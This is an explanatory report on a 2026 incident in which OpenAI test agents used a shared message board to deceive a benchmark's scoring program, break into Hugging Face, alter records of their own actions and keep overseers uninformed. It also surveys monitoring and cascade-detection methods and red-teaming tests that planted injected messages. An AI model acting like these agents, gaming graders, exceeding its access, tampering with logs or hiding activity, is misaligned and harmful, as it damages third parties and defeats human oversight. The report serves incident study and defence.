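In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of messages exchanged among about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. Researchers have tested most cascade-detection methods by planting attacks in small teams of agents. This network was far larger, and nobody had planted the behaviour that spread.

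In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed which agents influenced which others. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information from their report.

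### How the attack grew out of a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7, and the behaviour then spread in five steps (times in UTC).

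1. Late on July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 opened a message board in an internal service that the agents shared. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
2. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the newcomer became the coordinator of a shared project to deceive the test's scoring program. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active.
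3. On July 10, an agent called 38148c obtained working logins for Hugging Face, and at about 04:40 the next morning it found a weakness in the company's systems. Another agent, CURRENT, reproduced the finding and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack.
4. On the afternoon of July 11, an agent called JAN183411 gained deeper access and became one of the attack's coordinators. About 60% of the board's messages and files now concerned the attack.
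5. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in total, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading rapidly, over 90% soon joined the attack.

Most agents don't seem to have joined on another agent's orders. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as having an interest in the scoring program, but only 25 as following a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour. The investigators had little time to check these labels.

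### One incident, three sets of roles

The board, the shared project and the attack spread through different agents. Applied to the published timeline, the definitions of the three roles give these answers:

| What spread | Origin | Bridge | Amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the main board | PHASEONE10841 | None needed, since agents found the board directly | No single agent stands out |
| The project to deceive the scoring program | Several agents with impossible tasks | PHASEONE10841, which gave its notes to the newcomer | The newcomer, as coordinator |
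| The attack on Hugging Face | 38148c | CURRENT, which reproduced and reposted the finding | Probably CURRENT at first, later JAN183411 and other coordinators |

The founder was the origin of one cascade and a bridge in another. It also contributed indirectly to the attack by posting on July 9 about a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, after which 38148c took up the search for a way in. An investigator would therefore trace the agents' interest in Hugging Face to the founder, but the successful technique to 38148c.

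The project's coordinator sent some assignments during the attack but wasn't one of the attack's main coordinators. CASPIAN's role formulas count all influence between agents, so they could easily give this agent a leading role in both the project and the attack. To avoid this, an investigator has to sort the messages by project first. Wijk and colleagues had a model sort the messages into 56 categories, then grouped the categories. The model so often confused two of them, tampering with records and deceiving the scoring program, that the researchers merged them.

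Counting only direct messages also understates the coordinator's reach, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

The founder started the board, but if an operator had stopped it, the agents would probably have used or opened another. Other agents had already opened a different board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. The founder's recorded reasoning also suggests it wrongly believed that the others had discovered messaging independently, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of who influenced whom.

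Agents' personal mailboxes show how investigators can distinguish copying from independent invention. One agent created a mailbox on July 9, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first one. The earliest clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. A method that treats the earliest example as the origin would identify the first agent as the source, though it probably influenced none of the others.

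A false claim helped drive the whole project. The agents believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such check. The founder passed this belief to the coordinator, but agents could also have got it from the paper describing the test, so the fact that they shared it doesn't by itself show who convinced whom.

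A different false claim did not spread. The agents' computing environments sometimes restarted, and one agent predicted the time of the next restart on thin evidence. Other agents quickly disproved the prediction, which they could check by waiting. The belief about scoring, by contrast, was hard to test because agents stopped running once they had submitted an answer.

### Rebuilding the sequence from transcripts

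Wijk and colleagues had two main records. The first was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were other messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that wrote each one. The search found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The investigators concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, but that these captured only a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board because many had gaps.

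An earlier selection of about 285 transcripts had covered only around 30% of the activity. At that stage, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned during their third visit, when they had the larger set, that it was an agent's name and usually meant the coordinator, who was the project's main amplifier.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The investigators therefore found the points where an agent saw the current time, then estimated the times in between. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:10 twenty steps later, they would date the tenth step to 10:05. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known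 times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger where an agent rarely saw a clock.

These estimates are good enough to show that 38148c's finding came before the rush to join, but they can't always show which agent acted first. Three agents seem to have found a way to alter the record of their own actions before the agent that popularized such a technique did. If the estimated times are right, the popular version was not the first, and it may have spread because its author posted instructions and ready-made code. Its author may have both originated and amplified the technique if the times are wrong.

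For the rest of the analysis, the investigators relied heavily on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and one of these searches produced the figure of about 700 attackers. It also picked out important messages and matched those that agents wrote with those that other agents read. Each reading received a score from 1 to 5 for how much the reader then changed its actions.

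The investigators squared these scores to compare projects, but the same method could rank amplifiers. A message that completely changed the plans of three agents would score 3 × 5² = 75, while one that slightly affected sixty agents would score 60 × 1² = 60. This score fits the definition of an amplifier better than a count of messages sent, but it depends on a model's judgment of what changed the reader's mind.

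GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran nearly all the others. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. They didn't notice it lying but couldn't rule that out.

The transcripts were also not fully reliable. In about 7% of them (at least 96), agents had altered parts of the record of their actions. The alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. Names on the board were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent reported accidentally impersonating another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. But only 19 agents published keys by the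 end of that day, and their 429 signed messages were less than 1% of the total. The transcript that produced a message was therefore much better evidence of who wrote it than the name in the message.

### When people noticed

The first warning came before the main board existed. Agents were already exchanging messages through the internal service on June 26. On July 4, their heavy traffic caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service on July 6, which erased the messages, and approved new experiments on July 7. By 17:00 on July 8, agents were writing to one another again. The old board was gone, but the new agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service.

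Hugging Face had noticed the attack by July 13, when it locked the agents out, and it disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack. By then, the main board had existed for more than eleven days.

An operator would have had to act much faster to limit the attack. The share of agents taking part climbed steeply from about 06:00 on July 11, only 80 minutes after 38148c's finding. No agent warned a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents in all the transcripts that considered doing so.

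Stopping the agents didn't end the board's influence either. After July 13, another group found the board and adopted the signing scheme the first group had left there.

### MoltBook and Microsoft's test network

Yee and Koh (2026) examined a much larger network but knew far less about each agent. Their paper, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (also known as *Molt Dynamics*), covers 90,704 agents over three weeks on MoltBook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents can post. They counted 10,323 cascades, defined as sets of posts by at least two agents that share a phrase of two to five words, and treated the earliest post in each cascade as its origin.

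The sizes of these cascades follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Above some minimum size, the number of cascades that reach size s is therefore proportional to s⁻¹·⁵⁷, so about one in every 37 cascades that reach a given size also reaches ten times that size. An operator of such a network can expect a few cascades far larger than the typical one.

A shared phrase, like a shared error, is weak evidence that one agent copied another. The cascade count also seems to depend on an unexplained cutoff. Among 2.7 million interactions, far more than 10,323 short phrases must appear in posts by two different agents, and the number of purely textual cascades is exactly 10,000. If the researchers kept only the most common phrases, the exponent may not describe smaller cascades.

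Two of their analyses of repeated exposure give opposing results. In one, the probability that an agent adopts a phrase rises from 0.8% with no exposure to about 22% after 22 exposures, then falls. In the other, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. This may be because receptive agents adopt a phrase early, so the agents with many exposures are mostly resistant ones.

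Yee and Koh also classify 7,603 agents as initiators and 474 as amplifiers, based on their overall behaviour. An amplifier is an agent with a high share of comments, whether or not anyone reuses them, so the label can't be used to identify who amplified a particular cascade.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) covers a smaller network, but the researchers knew where each cascade began because they planted the harmful messages. They tested a live internal platform on which more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent direct messages and traded goods.

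In one test, an agent received a message with instructions to hand over private data and forward the request. The message passed through all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits. Each agent passed it to one other agent, so this cascade has an origin but no obvious amplifier, although applying CASPIAN's formula would still identify one.

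In another test, the attacker persuaded an agent to post a false accusation against a third agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented supporting evidence. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, or 36%. Its post hid the attacker, so a monitor that recorded only the forum would identify this agent as the origin and miss the attacker's earlier contact with it.

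Rewording can also hide the source. In a third test, an agent turned the attacker's short request into its own friendly questionnaire and sent it to the target. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker, so a search for shared phrases would probably have missed the connection. Microsoft Research concludes that only a record of how messages moved through the network can reveal such a connection.

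Resistance spread in a similar way. One agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked. A monitor that looked only at the pattern of spread could mistake this for an attack. The tests are case studies, so they show that such cascades can happen but not how often. The researchers also didn't test whether a monitor could identify each agent's role.

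### Posts on public wikis and an epidemic model

Outside investigators can sometimes trace agents without a company's internal records. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The investigators believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The German-language wiki keeps edits longer than 64 characters, so the investigators could restore deleted pages and follow what the agents wrote. They had no transcripts showing what each agent had read or why it acted.

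A volunteer moderator could have raised the alarm early in this case. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports in its timeline that the moderator noticed the agents' posts and removed them on June 2. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week.

Nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same wiki. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) suggest that the explanation could be a hidden channel, a common input or independent discovery. They compare such incidents to epidemics, with a few agents starting harmful behaviour and many others adopting it, but don't analyse data from the incidents.

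Their experiments do support one part of the comparison. On 20 simulated tasks, agents running on four models took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal runs. When the researchers gave them a history in which harmful work was already under way, the share rose to between 40% and 95%. In the simplest version of the model, the behaviour can keep spreading if

d × q > 1

Here d is the number of agents a carrier passes the behaviour to before it stops, and q is the chance that each one adopts it. If q is 0.40, a carrier has to reach more than 2.5 agents on average for the behaviour to keep spreading, which is easy on a public board. But the histories were artificial, and an agent that carries out a harmful action doesn't necessarily pass it on. Wu and colleagues write that measuring the rate of spread would require experiments on groups of connected agents.

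### Which methods could have handled the July incident

A simple monitor might have been enough to detect the board. In an ordinary team, it is hard to distinguish a cascade from busy cooperation, but these agents were supposed to have no contact, so any message between them was reason for an alarm. The operator would only have had to watch the shared service for entries that one agent wrote and others read. However, the operator would have had to know that agents could use the service as a channel, and these agents also communicated in other places.

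Methods that estimate influence or assign roles would have had more trouble:

| Method | Could it have run at this scale? | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for single messages | Yes, at about nine messages a minute on average | Each message makes sense without its context |
| Search for unusual agents | Probably, but untested | Most agents behave normally |
| CASPIAN | Only with major changes | The operator knows the possible connections, and agents act in shared turns |
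| Rumour centrality | Yes, but with little value | The claim travels along a limited set of links |
| Lineage | Yes, afterwards | Names and records are reliable |
| Counterfactual replay | Not for the whole incident | The same models and surroundings are available again |

If OpenAI had applied CASPIAN as published, it would have missed the messages on the board, because it discards events between agents that have no connection in the system's design. Without this rule, and with a separate event for each recipient, 63,000 messages visible to 1,199 other agents would have become about 76 million events, in addition to the millions of influence estimates per turn. The agents also started at different times and ran for different periods, so they had no common turns. An operator could use ten-minute windows instead, but Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test their alarm rule this way.

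Once over 90% of the active agents had joined the attack, a search for unusual agents would probably have flagged those that stayed out, including one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it.

The investigators could not replay the whole incident because the research model that ran most of the agents was unavailable to them and, according to OpenAI, to its own researchers. If the model became available, investigators could repeatedly give an agent access to an isolated copy of the board, with and without CURRENT's post. The difference in how often the agent tried to join the attack would measure the post's effect on a single reader, but not its effect on the hundreds of agents that were also influencing one another.
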